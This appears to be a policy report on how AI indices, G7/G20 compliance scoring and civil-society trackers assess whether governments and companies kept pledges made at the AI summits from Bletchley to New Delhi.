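Researchers began comparing countries' AI policies long before anyone thought of tracking summit pledges. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares at least nine such indices, many of them on investment, readiness or adoption. Two are more relevant to pledges because their makers start from international commitments on ethics and human rights.

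The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy organisation, has published the AI and Democratic Values Index every year since 2021, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). The sixth edition, from 2026, covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages. CAIDP's director, Rotenberg, explained in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026) that researchers use laws and other official documents to score each country on 12 metrics, and then place it in one of five tiers.

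Several of these metrics concern promises. For instance, CAIDP asks separately whether a country has endorsed the OECD's AI principles and whether it has implemented them, a distinction that shadow reporting also requires. But none of the 12 metrics refers to a declaration from the AI summit series.

CAIDP campaigned for the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and countries earn points on one of CAIDP's metrics by endorsing it. This is not improper, and CAIDP is open about it, but a government could lose marks for declining to endorse a treaty it never promised to endorse.

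The Global Index on Responsible AI comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa. Its second edition appeared on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reported, and it covers 135 countries. The makers turned international texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into indicators, then hired one local expert per country to collect the evidence. The method is in Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release that puts the total at more than 68,000 data points. (Elsewhere the Global Center on AI Governance gives a figure of more than 100,000 and mentions over 150 researchers, perhaps because it counts validation work as well.)

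For this edition, the researchers looked more closely at whether governments put their policies into practice. They counted a policy as implemented only if they found concrete evidence, such as a budget, a programme or an oversight body. They found such evidence in 55 per cent of the cases where a framework was in force, and in 45 per cent of those in the Global South. This is probably the best available evidence that governments often fail to implement their AI policies. However, it covers national frameworks, most of which have no particular connection to the commitments ministers signed in Seoul.

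The British and Canadian governments helped to fund the index, which includes both countries. There is no obvious sign that the funding improved Canada's score, which was 55 out of 100, lower than Brazil's, Chile's or Uruguay's.

### Why a good ranking does not show a kept pledge

Canada does much better with CAIDP, which places it in the top tier. Rotenberg listed Canada's main AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, among its strengths and described it as "in progress", but the same presentation records that the bill failed to pass Parliament. CAIDP says Canada earned its place through existing strengths, such as its privacy law, and not through comprehensive AI legislation. That is a defensible way to rank countries, but it means that a place in the top tier doesn't show that Canada has delivered on its AI promises.

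The United Kingdom is an even better test because it co-chaired the Seoul summit. CAIDP puts it in the top tier and mentions its AI safety institute and its role as summit host. The country ranks seventh in the world in the Global Index on Responsible AI. Neither result shows whether British officials ever drafted a proposal on thresholds.

One problem is that a ranking combines many things into one result. A strong data protection authority can make up for a forgotten promise, and a government can get points for laws it passed years before the first summit. Rankings also describe a country's position at a given time, while judging a pledge with a deadline requires checking what happened before that date. And if governments fail to produce a paper they promised jointly, the failure may not affect any country's score.

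A poor ranking is equally weak evidence that a government has broken a promise. CAIDP puts India in its fourth tier, with China and Russia, but India might still have done everything it promised in the New Delhi declaration.

The evidence behind the indices' scores is more useful than the scores themselves. The data in the Global Index on Responsible AI run from 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, to 30 September 2025, and cover the first three summits. A group in Nigeria that wanted to know whether its government had built the "risk-based policies" mentioned at Bletchley could start with the local expert's evidence, pick out the policies that fit the clause, and ignore the country's overall score.

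### Databases and maps

Policy databases offer similar information without a ranking. The OECD's Policy Navigator covers policies and instruments from more than 80 countries, according to *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). AGORA, an archive run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, collects the texts of AI laws, regulations and standards, mostly American ones, with summaries and subject tags. Both are ongoing collections with no yearly edition. Researchers can use them to find out whether a law exists and when it passed, but have to compare the law with the pledge themselves to judge whether it fulfils the pledge.

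Databases work best for documents that legislatures and regulators produce, and are poorly suited to summit declarations. The *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue of such databases, lists what they collectively miss. It describes voluntary commitments and other non-binding rules as "poorly mapped". It also lists enforcement and its outcomes as a gap, since many trackers record which laws passed but few record what happened next. A shadow report on AI pledges needs information on both voluntary commitments and their outcomes.

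Some researchers are studying how these documents fit together. In April 2026 the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels run jointly, discussed a draft report called *Decoding AI Governance*. According to Tanner and colleagues, the draft sorts AI policy instruments into layers, from broad principles to less abstract instruments, and finds that the number of layers grew from eight to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. It also plots the instruments by theme, such as safety or transparency, and traces which documents are "anchors" that later ones build on and which are "hooks" that attach to those anchors.

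Such a map could show that a national law took its wording from a summit declaration, which would be useful evidence of follow-through. But it could not show that a government had ignored the declaration, because inaction produces no document to map. Participants at the April meeting pointed out a related weakness, that an instrument may not do in practice what it was intended to do, and asked for the maps to record what was actually working.

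### The instruments side by side

Inviting governments to reply matters more when tracking pledges than when tracking most other subjects, because the government may be the only one that can produce a missing document. CAIDP comes closest to the exchange between a treaty body and a state, with an email address where anyone, including officials, can send revisions and updates.

In the table, "judges governments" means that someone reaches a verdict on what governments have done, whether or not they promised to do it. The entries for PAI's two projects describe its plans.

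| Instrument | Unit measured | Judges governments? | Independence | Frequency | Invites a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Progress Hub (PAI) | An organisation's action | No | Contributors report on themselves; partners help to fund it | Continuous; public from spring 2027 | Contributors write their own entries |
| Measures of Progress report (PAI) | Results of the actions in the Hub | Not clear yet | PAI publishes it; a working group with outside members guides it | Yearly | Not announced |
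| AI and Democratic Values Index (CAIDP) | A country's policies and practices | Yes | Non-profit that also campaigns on AI policy | Yearly since 2021 | Yes, corrections by email |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | A country's policies, their implementation and civil society activity | Yes | Think tank with British and Canadian government funding | Two editions so far | Offers contact with local researchers |
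| Policy Navigator (OECD) | A policy or instrument | No | Governments are the OECD's members | Continuous | No verdict to answer |
| AGORA | A legal or policy text | No | University research group | Continuous | No verdict to answer |
| *Decoding AI Governance* | An instrument and its links to others | No | Researchers, with discussion at a Brookings and CEPS forum | One draft so far | Comments on the draft, but no verdict to answer |

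## How are governments scored on the AI pledges they make at the G7 and G20?

Volunteers at the University of Toronto have graded governments on their summit promises since 1996, and some of the promises they now grade are about AI. They cover the G7, which consists of seven rich democracies and the EU, and the G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Leaders of both groups usually meet once a year to discuss many subjects, from trade to wars. These summits are separate from the AI summit series, so the Toronto scores don't measure whether governments kept promises made at Bletchley or Seoul. The G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023 is also separate from the AI summit held in that city. The scores do show what happens when outsiders grade each government on each pledge in a loosely worded declaration.

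The G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group score governments on these pledges, mostly with students, and take no direct funding for the work. Politicians have noticed the results. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) reprints a 2015 remark by Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, who cited the Toronto figures and added that Germany, with its 87%, "comes off pretty well".

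### From declaration to score

The rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts first read everything the leaders issued and count the commitments. A sentence counts if it is distinct from the others, precise enough to measure, politically binding, and about future action by the leaders' own governments or institutions. Verbs such as "will", "agree" and "pledge" normally count, while "welcome", "note" and "look forward to" do not. A team from RANEPA, a Russian state academy, has also identified G20 commitments, according to Rapson and Kirton (2024).

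Next they choose which commitments to score, since there are too many to check. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. The number scored depends partly on how many volunteers are available. The selection should cover the summit's main themes and documents. After that, the selectors can prefer pledges that a government could carry out within a year, that can be checked against reliable information, and that are easy to write scoring rules for.

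For each chosen pledge, the group then writes down what would count as full, partial and non-compliance. Analysts go as far as looking up ordinary words such as "foster" and "equal" in a dictionary. They search official websites, documents and news reports for what each government did after the summit, and give it one of three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance, work in progress, or a failure caused by something outside the executive's control
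- −1 for no compliance, or for action that goes against the pledge

A government also gets −1 if a thorough search finds no evidence either way. The analyst must then list the sources searched, so readers can see where the gap is.

The G7 group publishes an interim report, which covers the period up to about the end of the year, when the presidency passes to the next host, and a final report just before the next summit. Final scores are usually higher than interim ones, as Goheen and van Nieuwstadt note in *G7 France*, a collection of briefings for the 2026 summit in Evian. But they can also be lower. The United States' average score on the Apulia pledges fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, according to Rudolph and MacKellar.

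Anyone, including a government, can email comments, and the group may change a score if new material turns up. Governments can therefore reply between the interim and final reports. But the group keeps all feedback anonymous, so if a ministry persuades the analysts to raise its score, readers never see its argument, whereas a state's written reply to a treaty body is public.

### A worked example with eight members

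The G7 has eight members for scoring purposes, because the EU gets its own mark. Suppose that five of them comply fully with a pledge, two comply partly and one does nothing. Their scores add up to 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, and dividing by eight gives an average of +0.50. To turn this into a percentage, the analysts add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100:

(0.50 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 75%

Only five of the eight governments kept their word, even though the score is 75%. Four full and four partial scores would also produce 75%, with no government failing outright. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*, report that result for a pledge on AI in small businesses. If all eight governments had started something and none had finished, the pledge would score 50%.

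### The scores on AI

The reports on three summits contain four pledges explicitly about AI. At the G20 in New Delhi, leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". G7 leaders promised in Apulia, Italy, in 2024 to work to ensure that AI promotes inclusion and equal opportunities at work. In Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, and to adopt AI themselves to help build secure and affordable energy systems.

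The New Delhi scores come from the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) and cover the period up to May 2024. The other scores are final.

| Member | AI governance talks (New Delhi, 2023) | AI at work (Apulia, 2024) | AI in small firms (Kananaskis, 2025) | AI in energy (Kananaskis, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
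| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Argentina, Mexico | 0 | – | – | – |
| Ten other G20 members | +1 each | – | – | – |
| Average | +0.90 (95%) | +0.88 (94%) | +0.75 (88%) | +0.75 (88%) |

Of these 44 verdicts, 37 are full compliance, seven are partial and none is a failure. All four averages are well above 78%, the G7's average across all subjects according to Scott's *G7 France*.

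The group does give low marks on other topics. In Kananaskis, leaders promised to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, and that pledge scored 31%, the lowest of the 20. Three governments got −1 and none got +1. One difference is that the minerals pledge called for a specific document, while none of the AI pledges required a particular product.

The New Delhi pledge was especially hard to break. A government needed to take some action on both international cooperation and discussions of AI governance. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus, and the analysts counted a country's agreement to it as "strong action" on cooperation. Since every G20 country had joined that consensus, it is hard to see how any of them could have scored −1. For several countries, the analysts also counted signing the Bletchley Declaration, another voluntary pledge,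 as evidence of compliance.

The marks are debatable even with so low a bar, and Argentina could fairly have complained about its own. It got only partial marks because the analyst found no strong action on international governance. Yet the same entry describes a regional AI conference that Argentina held in October 2023, partly on guidelines for regulating AI across South America. Brazil got full marks for hosting events and holding talks with other governments. Different analysts wrote the two entries, under the same lead analyst and director.

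### How Canada got full marks in Apulia

The Apulia pledge had a stricter test. A government needed at least four "strong actions" to score +1. These could include retraining schemes, AI education for marginalised communities, or funding for research on how AI will change work. A government scored 0 if it took one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending a meeting or consulting labour organisations. A government that promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusion would score −1.

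Rudolph and MacKellar list more than two dozen Canadian actions. The largest include a fund of up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing power and a C$200 million regional programme to help businesses develop and adopt AI. They also list speeches, ministerial meetings, a C$79.1 million investment in an Ericsson telecoms project and Justin Trudeau's attendance at the Paris AI summit. They even count the launch of Canada's AI safety institute, on the grounds that it would anticipate changes in technological work and protect workers.

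The record gives dates and sources that a reader can use to dispute the score. Canada clearly did a lot about AI, but it is less clear that it took four strong actions for inclusion and equal opportunity. Four of the entries describe the regional programme, which mainly funds businesses. The analyst does not label each action as strong or weak. The summary counts online surveys and engagement with communities as strong actions, though the scoring rules treat consultation as weak. A stricter reader could easily have given Canada a 0. France got a 0 for a record that included an AI training course for staff of its economy ministry.

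### Complying with a pledge and being changed by it

A government complies with a pledge if it does what it promised, but the pledge has changed the government's behavior only if it would otherwise have acted differently. For example, someone who promises to keep brushing their teeth will probably comply perfectly, even though the promise makes no difference to what they do.

The Toronto scores measure compliance. The Global Governance Program asks analysts to look for conscious effort after the summit, but its manual states that "strict causality" is not required and that a government could comply by chance. A government that had already done everything a pledge requires before making it gets +1 as long as it does not go back on the pledge. The program cautions that nobody can assume a G7 commitment caused a government's behaviour without tracing in detail how the decision came about.

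Canada's AI safety institute was part of a C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 federal budget, which the government presented in April, two months before G7 leaders met in Apulia. Canada would presumably have opened the institute without the Apulia pledge.

Governments count their own work in much the same way. In December 2025 the G7 (2025) published an account of how members were carrying out the Kananaskis roadmap on AI in small firms. It covers "existing and planned" initiatives, including a Japanese law from May 2025 and a British plan from January 2025, both older than the pledge. There is better evidence of an effect in the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), from the same month, in which ministers set out practical steps for smaller firms and wrote that they were responding to the leaders' commitments from June. The pledge does seem to have led to that document,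 but it may not have led any government to spend more on small firms.

A high score might also mean the pledge was easy to keep. People connected with the group have tried to test for this for decades. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, Juricevic (2000) graded the ambition of pledges out of five, partly by whether they changed the status quo or merely maintained it. In March 2026 John Kirton, the group's director, added a quicker test to the manual. It classes verbs such as "adopt", "implement" and "promote" as ambitious, because they promise more than before, and "continue", "sustain" and "support" as unambitious.

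By this test, Kirton reported that members had complied much better with the ambitious Kananaskis pledges, at 78%, than with the unambitious ones, at 35%, as of December 2025. This would suggest that easy pledges do not inflate the scores. However, the 35% is a product of the method. Kirton had halved the scores of the unambitious pledges as a penalty, and then compared the halved figure with the full one. Twelve of the 20 pledges were ambitious and the average for all 20 was 75%, so the other eight must have averaged about 71% before the penalty:

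(75 − 0.6 × 78) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 71%

The real gap was therefore about seven percentage points, still in the same direction. Kirton found a larger gap for the 1996 summit, 78% against 60%. But analysts cannot tell much from a verb about how hard a pledge is to keep. "Adopt AI" in energy systems counts as ambitious and "sustain investments" in small firms does not, yet both pledges scored 88%. A government could easily adopt one more AI tool for its electricity grid, while keeping up a large spending programme might mean overcoming opposition from the finance ministry. To judge difficulty, analysts would need to know what each government was already doing and planning when it signed. No outside team appears to have re-scored the AI pledges to check the verdicts.

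### How the choice of pledges affects the average

At Kananaskis, leaders made 70 commitments on AI and other digital technologies, and just over 67% of them concerned AI, according to Scott. The group scored two of these roughly 47 AI pledges. At Apulia, it scored one of about 28.

With only two AI pledges from Kananaskis assessed, the choice of pledges strongly affects the average. Both averaged +0.75. If the group had picked a third AI pledge and every member had failed it, the average for AI would have dropped from 88% to 58%. One candidate was the pledge on using AI in the public sector, which is not among the 20 chosen, although the G7 Research Group reported that leaders gave ministers an explicit mandate on it. The group's preference for pledges that governments can carry out within a year may raise scores, since it could leave out slow and difficult work, but there is no sign that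 the group chose pledges to flatter anyone.

The overall score also depends on which subjects the chosen pledges cover. The six digital pledges from Kananaskis, which include quantum computing and data security, averaged 91%, and the other fourteen averaged 76%. The published total of 80% would have been different with more or fewer digital pledges, even if every government had behaved the same. The Global Governance Program warns that the selection is not random and that the chosen pledges are not always the most important ones on their subject.

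Scott, a legal adviser to the group and a senior lawyer at the technology company Cisco, advises leaders to improve compliance by making more commitments on AI. If new AI pledges are as open-ended as the current ones, following this advice could well raise the scores without changing much else.

Scorers can select only from the promises leaders made. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* pointed to the risk of losing control of advanced AI and argued that G7 countries were well placed to act together on such problems. Both scored pledges are about using more AI. A government can get full marks while doing nothing about the risks, which is why the manual reminds readers that the scores are based on what leaders promised rather than what the problem requires.

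### What would carry over to the AI summits

The Toronto analysts' most useful practice to copy is scoring each member separately on a joint promise. When G7 leaders say "we will", the analysts presume that every member has to act. They did this even for the minerals roadmap, which members were supposed to write together. The Seoul ministers' plan for joint proposals on severe AI risks is also a joint promise, and an outside group could score each of its 28 signatories on whether it drafted, commented or did nothing. Writing separate scoring rules for each pledge would also help, particularly if the group published them before collecting evidence, so that governments could object to a definition before they knew their score.

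The manual counts "we support the efforts" of an institution as a commitment. Under a similar rule, the Seoul leaders' lukewarm support for AI safety institutes would also count, but the Bletchley line about looking forward to meeting again in 2024 would not, even though it comes closest to passing the four-part test for whether outsiders can check a pledge. A tracker for the AI summits should probably apply that test instead of classifying pledges by their verbs.

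Scoring from one summit to the next works for the G7 because its summits are about a year apart, but the AI summits are irregular. Governments had less than seven months between Bletchley and Seoul, but will have sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva, so a fixed period of twelve months would be fairer. The manual also acknowledges that breaking a promise may be wise if conditions change or new knowledge appears. This matters for AI because a threshold that seemed sensible in 2024 could be obsolete two years later. A government should be able to say so in a published reply.

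The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. Scoring 20 pledges for eight members takes 160 verdicts, and the final Kananaskis report is 671 pages long. Scoring the same number for the 90 countries and the EU that endorsed the New Delhi AI declaration would take 1,820 verdicts. Volunteers could not do that properly, and they would find far less published material for many of the smaller countries. It would make more sense to score a few pledges for all signatories, or to have national organisations each cover their own government.

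A tracker for the AI summits should not adopt the rule that missing evidence means −1. The Global Governance Program acknowledges that incomplete information tends to lower scores. This may be tolerable for the G7, whose members publish a great deal, but the summit tracker should keep "no evidence found" as a separate verdict and leave it out of the average.

In one respect, it is easier to test whether a pledge changed anything at the AI summits than at the G7, because some governments attended the summits without signing. Every G7 member is party to the leaders' joint commitments, so the group has no non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers could compare what Brazil and Ireland, which stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement, and similar countries that joined it were doing before and after May 2024. The comparison would be imperfect, because governments that sign are probably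 keener on the subject to begin with. But if the signatories did no more than the others, it would be hard to argue that signing had made much difference.

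## Which summit pledges were kept?

Nobody has scored the AI summits the way the Toronto researchers score the G7. The evidence on the pledges is scattered across government documents, the websites of the bodies governments set up, news reports and two assessments by civil society groups. It is enough to judge whether some pledges were kept, but others cannot be judged on any evidence because governments never said exactly what they would do.

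| Summit | Pledge | Verdict | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Support a shared scientific report | Kept | Yoshua Bengio, with a mostly British secretariat |
| Bletchley | Meet again in 2024 | Kept | South Korea and the UK, as hosts |
| Bletchley | Build risk-based policies at home | Differs by country | Each government |
| Seoul | Develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris | No evidence found | Nobody named |
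| Seoul | Share best practices and evaluation datasets | Impossible to judge from outside | Nobody named |
| Paris | Start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI | Kept | The UN |
| Paris | Fund AI in the public interest | Partly kept | Current AI, a new foundation |
| Paris | Build a coalition on sustainable AI | Kept, though it required little | France and two UN agencies |
| Paris | Set up an observatory on AI and energy | Kept | The International Energy Agency |
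| Paris | Keep addressing risks to information integrity | Impossible to judge | Nobody named |
| New Delhi | Work to foster shared understanding | Impossible to judge | Nobody named |

"No evidence found" is not the same as "not kept", a verdict that no pledge in the table gets.

Every pledge that governments kept had a person or an organisation in charge, while nobody was responsible for the thresholds proposals. This may not be why the pledges were kept, since governments are more likely to appoint someone when they already intend to do the work.

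### Bletchley: the International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The writers then put out two shorter updates because the technology was changing so quickly, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Governments have done more than they promised, since they had agreed to support one report.

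For most governments, support means nominating an expert to the report's advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries did this for the second edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The countries include China and every other signatory of the November 2023 declaration except the United States. The first edition had listed the US Department of Commerce. Bengio said American officials commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. It is unclear why. Strictly speaking, the United States has not broken its promise, which covered only the first report, but the second edition lacks the support of the country where most leading AI developers are based.

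Nominating an expert does not commit a government to the findings. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The British government does much more of the work, since nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other five work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. If a future British government stopped supporting the series, it would need a new host.

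The second edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and his co-writers now concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel, which he co-chairs.

Governments wanted the report to inform their decisions, but it is much harder to show that it has done so. France had supported the first edition, but Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, accused the French hosts of dismissing it only weeks after publication. Governments promised only to commission evidence, so they can keep that promise and still ignore the evidence. A shadow report would therefore have to record separately whether governments commissioned the evidence and whether they used it.

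### Meeting again, and policies at home

The Bletchley signatories met again in Seoul in May 2024, as they had said they would, and two more summits have followed. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), attendance grew from about 100 at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, the first summit that people could attend without an invitation.

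Governments at Bletchley also resolved to deepen their cooperation on frontier risks, but the summits have focused less on those risks over time. RUSI said Paris had abandoned the caution of the earlier meetings. Alanoca and Okolo thought New Delhi continued the "clear move away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national champions. A tracker that recorded only whether each meeting took place would not show this change. Governments may still be cooperating on frontier risks elsewhere, particularly through their AI safety institutes.

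The pledge to build risk-based policies has to be judged country by country, and the verdicts can differ widely, as the two largest Western signatories show. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

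The EU clearly has a risk-based policy, although it delayed a central part of it. But the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Bletchley, so the pledge cannot be the reason the law exists. The American case is more debatable. Officials will select certain models for special attention, which is a way of basing policy on risk, but developers can decline to take part. The Bletchley signatories agreed that national approaches might differ, so the American government could reasonably argue that it has kept the pledge.

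### Seoul: no sign of the thresholds proposals

Ministers in Seoul set themselves the ambition of developing proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit. No such proposal appears to be public.

The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes their voluntary commitments. It contains no thresholds and does not mention any proposals for them. Governments could have considered a paper of proposals in private, but many people would have known about it if 28 signatories had prepared it with companies, academics and civil society, as they planned.

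By the time the proposals were due, France had widened the Paris summit's agenda well beyond safety. The US government had also changed since the Biden administration signed, with Donald Trump taking office three weeks before the summit opened. These changes may have made a joint paper difficult, but the other 27 signatories could still have published what they had.

Governments do not seem to have caught up since. The New Delhi declaration contains no thresholds either. In a foreword to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised "dangerous capability thresholds" as a practical approach, but wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were still immature and had few quantitative benchmarks. India had signed the Seoul statement 21 months earlier. If Vaishnaw had known of an agreed proposal, or even a serious draft,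 he might have been expected to mention it there.

The American executive order of June 2026 is perhaps the nearest thing to a government threshold since then. According to Tanner and colleagues, it sets up a process for designating "covered frontier models", so officials must have some test for which models qualify. But the process is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test resembles what ministers intended. The other Seoul signatories had no evident part in the process.

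So far, there is no sign that governments have followed through on the most specific promise they have made at any of the four summits. Evidence of unpublished drafts, or of preparatory work in another body such as the OECD, would raise the verdict to "partly kept".

### Who checked the companies' promises?

The sixteen companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which was also the ministers' deadline. In this case, somebody did check whether they kept the promise.

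The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded each company in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that six of the sixteen had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise and that the other ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not.

The Midas Project also graded companies on how good their policies were, from a B- for Anthropic to an F for six companies. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could therefore publish everything it had promised and still get a mediocre grade, so the count of components is a better measure of whether a company kept its word than its grade.

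Even the count requires some judgement. Meta's policy, for example, limited certain security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that it might not follow its own protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. A strict assessor could say that policies with such exceptions do not meet the Seoul commitments, which were about stopping when risks become too high, while a more lenient one could say that the companies promised to publish a framework and did so.

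The tracker also comes from a small organisation that campaigns for stricter behaviour by AI companies, and its maker described the grades as one opinionated take that people should not treat too seriously. The assessors could see only what companies had made public by February 2025, and several companies have written or rewritten their policies since.

In a more recent count, Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025. The figure combines first frameworks with revisions of old ones, and it may include companies that never signed in Seoul, so it does not show that 12 of the sixteen signatories have now complied.

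Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have published its own check of the pledges. The British government came closest, since its AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat for the report that contains the count of 12. But independent experts wrote that report, and they were surveying the industry rather than checking whether each signatory had kept its promise.

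The two governments had not formally promised to carry out such a check, so they did not break a pledge by not doing one. The omission is still strange, given that they had announced the commitments as an achievement of their summit. The documents were public, there were only sixteen companies, and a small non-profit, The Midas Project, had results ready within days of the deadline. A government department could have done the same at very little cost, and could also have asked the companies for material that The Midas Project could not obtain.

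### Paris: money promised and money spent

The platform for public interest AI in the Paris statement became Current AI, a non-profit foundation that supports open AI projects and datasets. Fortune (2025) reported just before the launch that Current AI would start with a $400 million endowment from the French government, other countries, technology companies and philanthropies. Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, called the $400 million an initial investment.

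Seventeen months later, the total pledged was about the same. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that commitments had passed $400 million, including €100 million from France, and that the foundation had only just started spending.

These reports call what seems to be the same sum an endowment, an investment and a commitment. An endowment is money that a foundation already holds, an investment has at least been decided, and a commitment may be only a signed letter. To judge whether the pledge was kept, a shadow reporter would need to know how much of the €100 million France has transferred, and how much came from each of the other countries that Fortune mentioned.

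The larger target looks distant. By July 2026, 17 of the 60 months had passed, or 28 per cent of the time, and the foundation had commitments for about 16 per cent of the money:

400 ÷ 2,500 = 16%

To reach its $2.5 billion goal at an even pace, the foundation would have needed to raise roughly $700 million by then. Fundraising is rarely even, though, and the foundation set the goal itself, so slow donations would not mean that a government broke a promise. "Partly kept" seems right for the pledge as a whole. France helped to create the body it announced, which now has a chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, and major funders. But the people it is meant to help had received very little from it by mid-2026.

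The Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched at the summit with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU, has a longer list of activities and no money to account for. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). By spring 2026 it had about 220 members and the support of 23 countries and international organisations.

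So far, the coalition has mostly connected people and publicised their work. Its online hub lists 25 initiatives to make AI greener and 41 that use AI for environmental purposes. Its coordinators are also working on common standards with three international standards bodies, and planned to publish a guide for public buyers of AI in the second half of 2026. They were still holding events that autumn, including a breakfast with Mistral AI.

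France and its partners have delivered the dialogue and collaboration they promised, but the promise was easy to keep. The Coalition for Sustainable AI describes itself as non-binding, and its members and supporters make no financial commitment. Governments that joined did not have to reduce the electricity their data centres use, or even publish a figure for it. All the information about the coalition's progress comes from the coalition itself, so nobody outside it has assessed whether its standards work or whether its hub has changed how anyone builds AI.

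One proposal from the Paris summit led to something outsiders can use. In the days after the summit, Euronews (2025) quoted a critic of the outcome who still looked forward to an observatory on AI's energy impact, planned with the International Energy Agency. The agency's Energy and AI Observatory is now online.

The UN dialogue on AI held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the UN scientific panel on AI presented its first report there. The Paris summit deserves only a small share of the credit, because its signatories had just reaffirmed a promise from the Global Digital Compact.

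### New Delhi after ten months

Ten months is a short time to judge a summit, but more time will not make the New Delhi declaration much easier to assess. In 2030, a shadow reporter will find it just as hard to decide whether governments have worked to foster shared understanding.

The summit's working groups produced more concrete results. The one on resilience, innovation and efficiency set up the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition to shrink AI models so that they use less energy without losing much accuracy. It has separate categories for text, audio and image models. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, which promotes the competition, planned to announce the winners in Geneva in July 2026.

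The same working group produced voluntary guiding principles, under which countries are "encouraged to consider" suitable national policies, such as using government purchasing to favour energy-efficient AI. A government could satisfy this by discussing the idea and rejecting it. Still, the coalition's planned guide for public buyers covers the same subject, so a national organisation could at least ask whether its government has adopted the guide or something similar.

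Much of the criticism of New Delhi is about how India ran the summit. Alanoca and Okolo object that technology executives set much of the tone and that organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions. They say organisers put a panel of women, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, in a distant room for the last session of the last day. These complaints are serious, particularly since the organisers had spoken of democratising AI, but they do not show that any government that endorsed the declaration has failed to carry it out.

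Before the Geneva summit in June 2027, India's government could also publish a check of the promises companies made to it. It would be better placed than the UK and South Korea were, because it has their example to draw on and more than six months left.

### The Future Society's assessment of Paris

For the second civil-society assessment, The Future Society compared the results of the Paris summit with recommendations to governments from a consultation held beforehand. The reported match is 55 per cent. The Future Society and four French partners ran the consultation in cooperation with the summit's French organisers, and The Future Society led the part with the experts. The consultation involved more than 10,000 citizens and over 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents.

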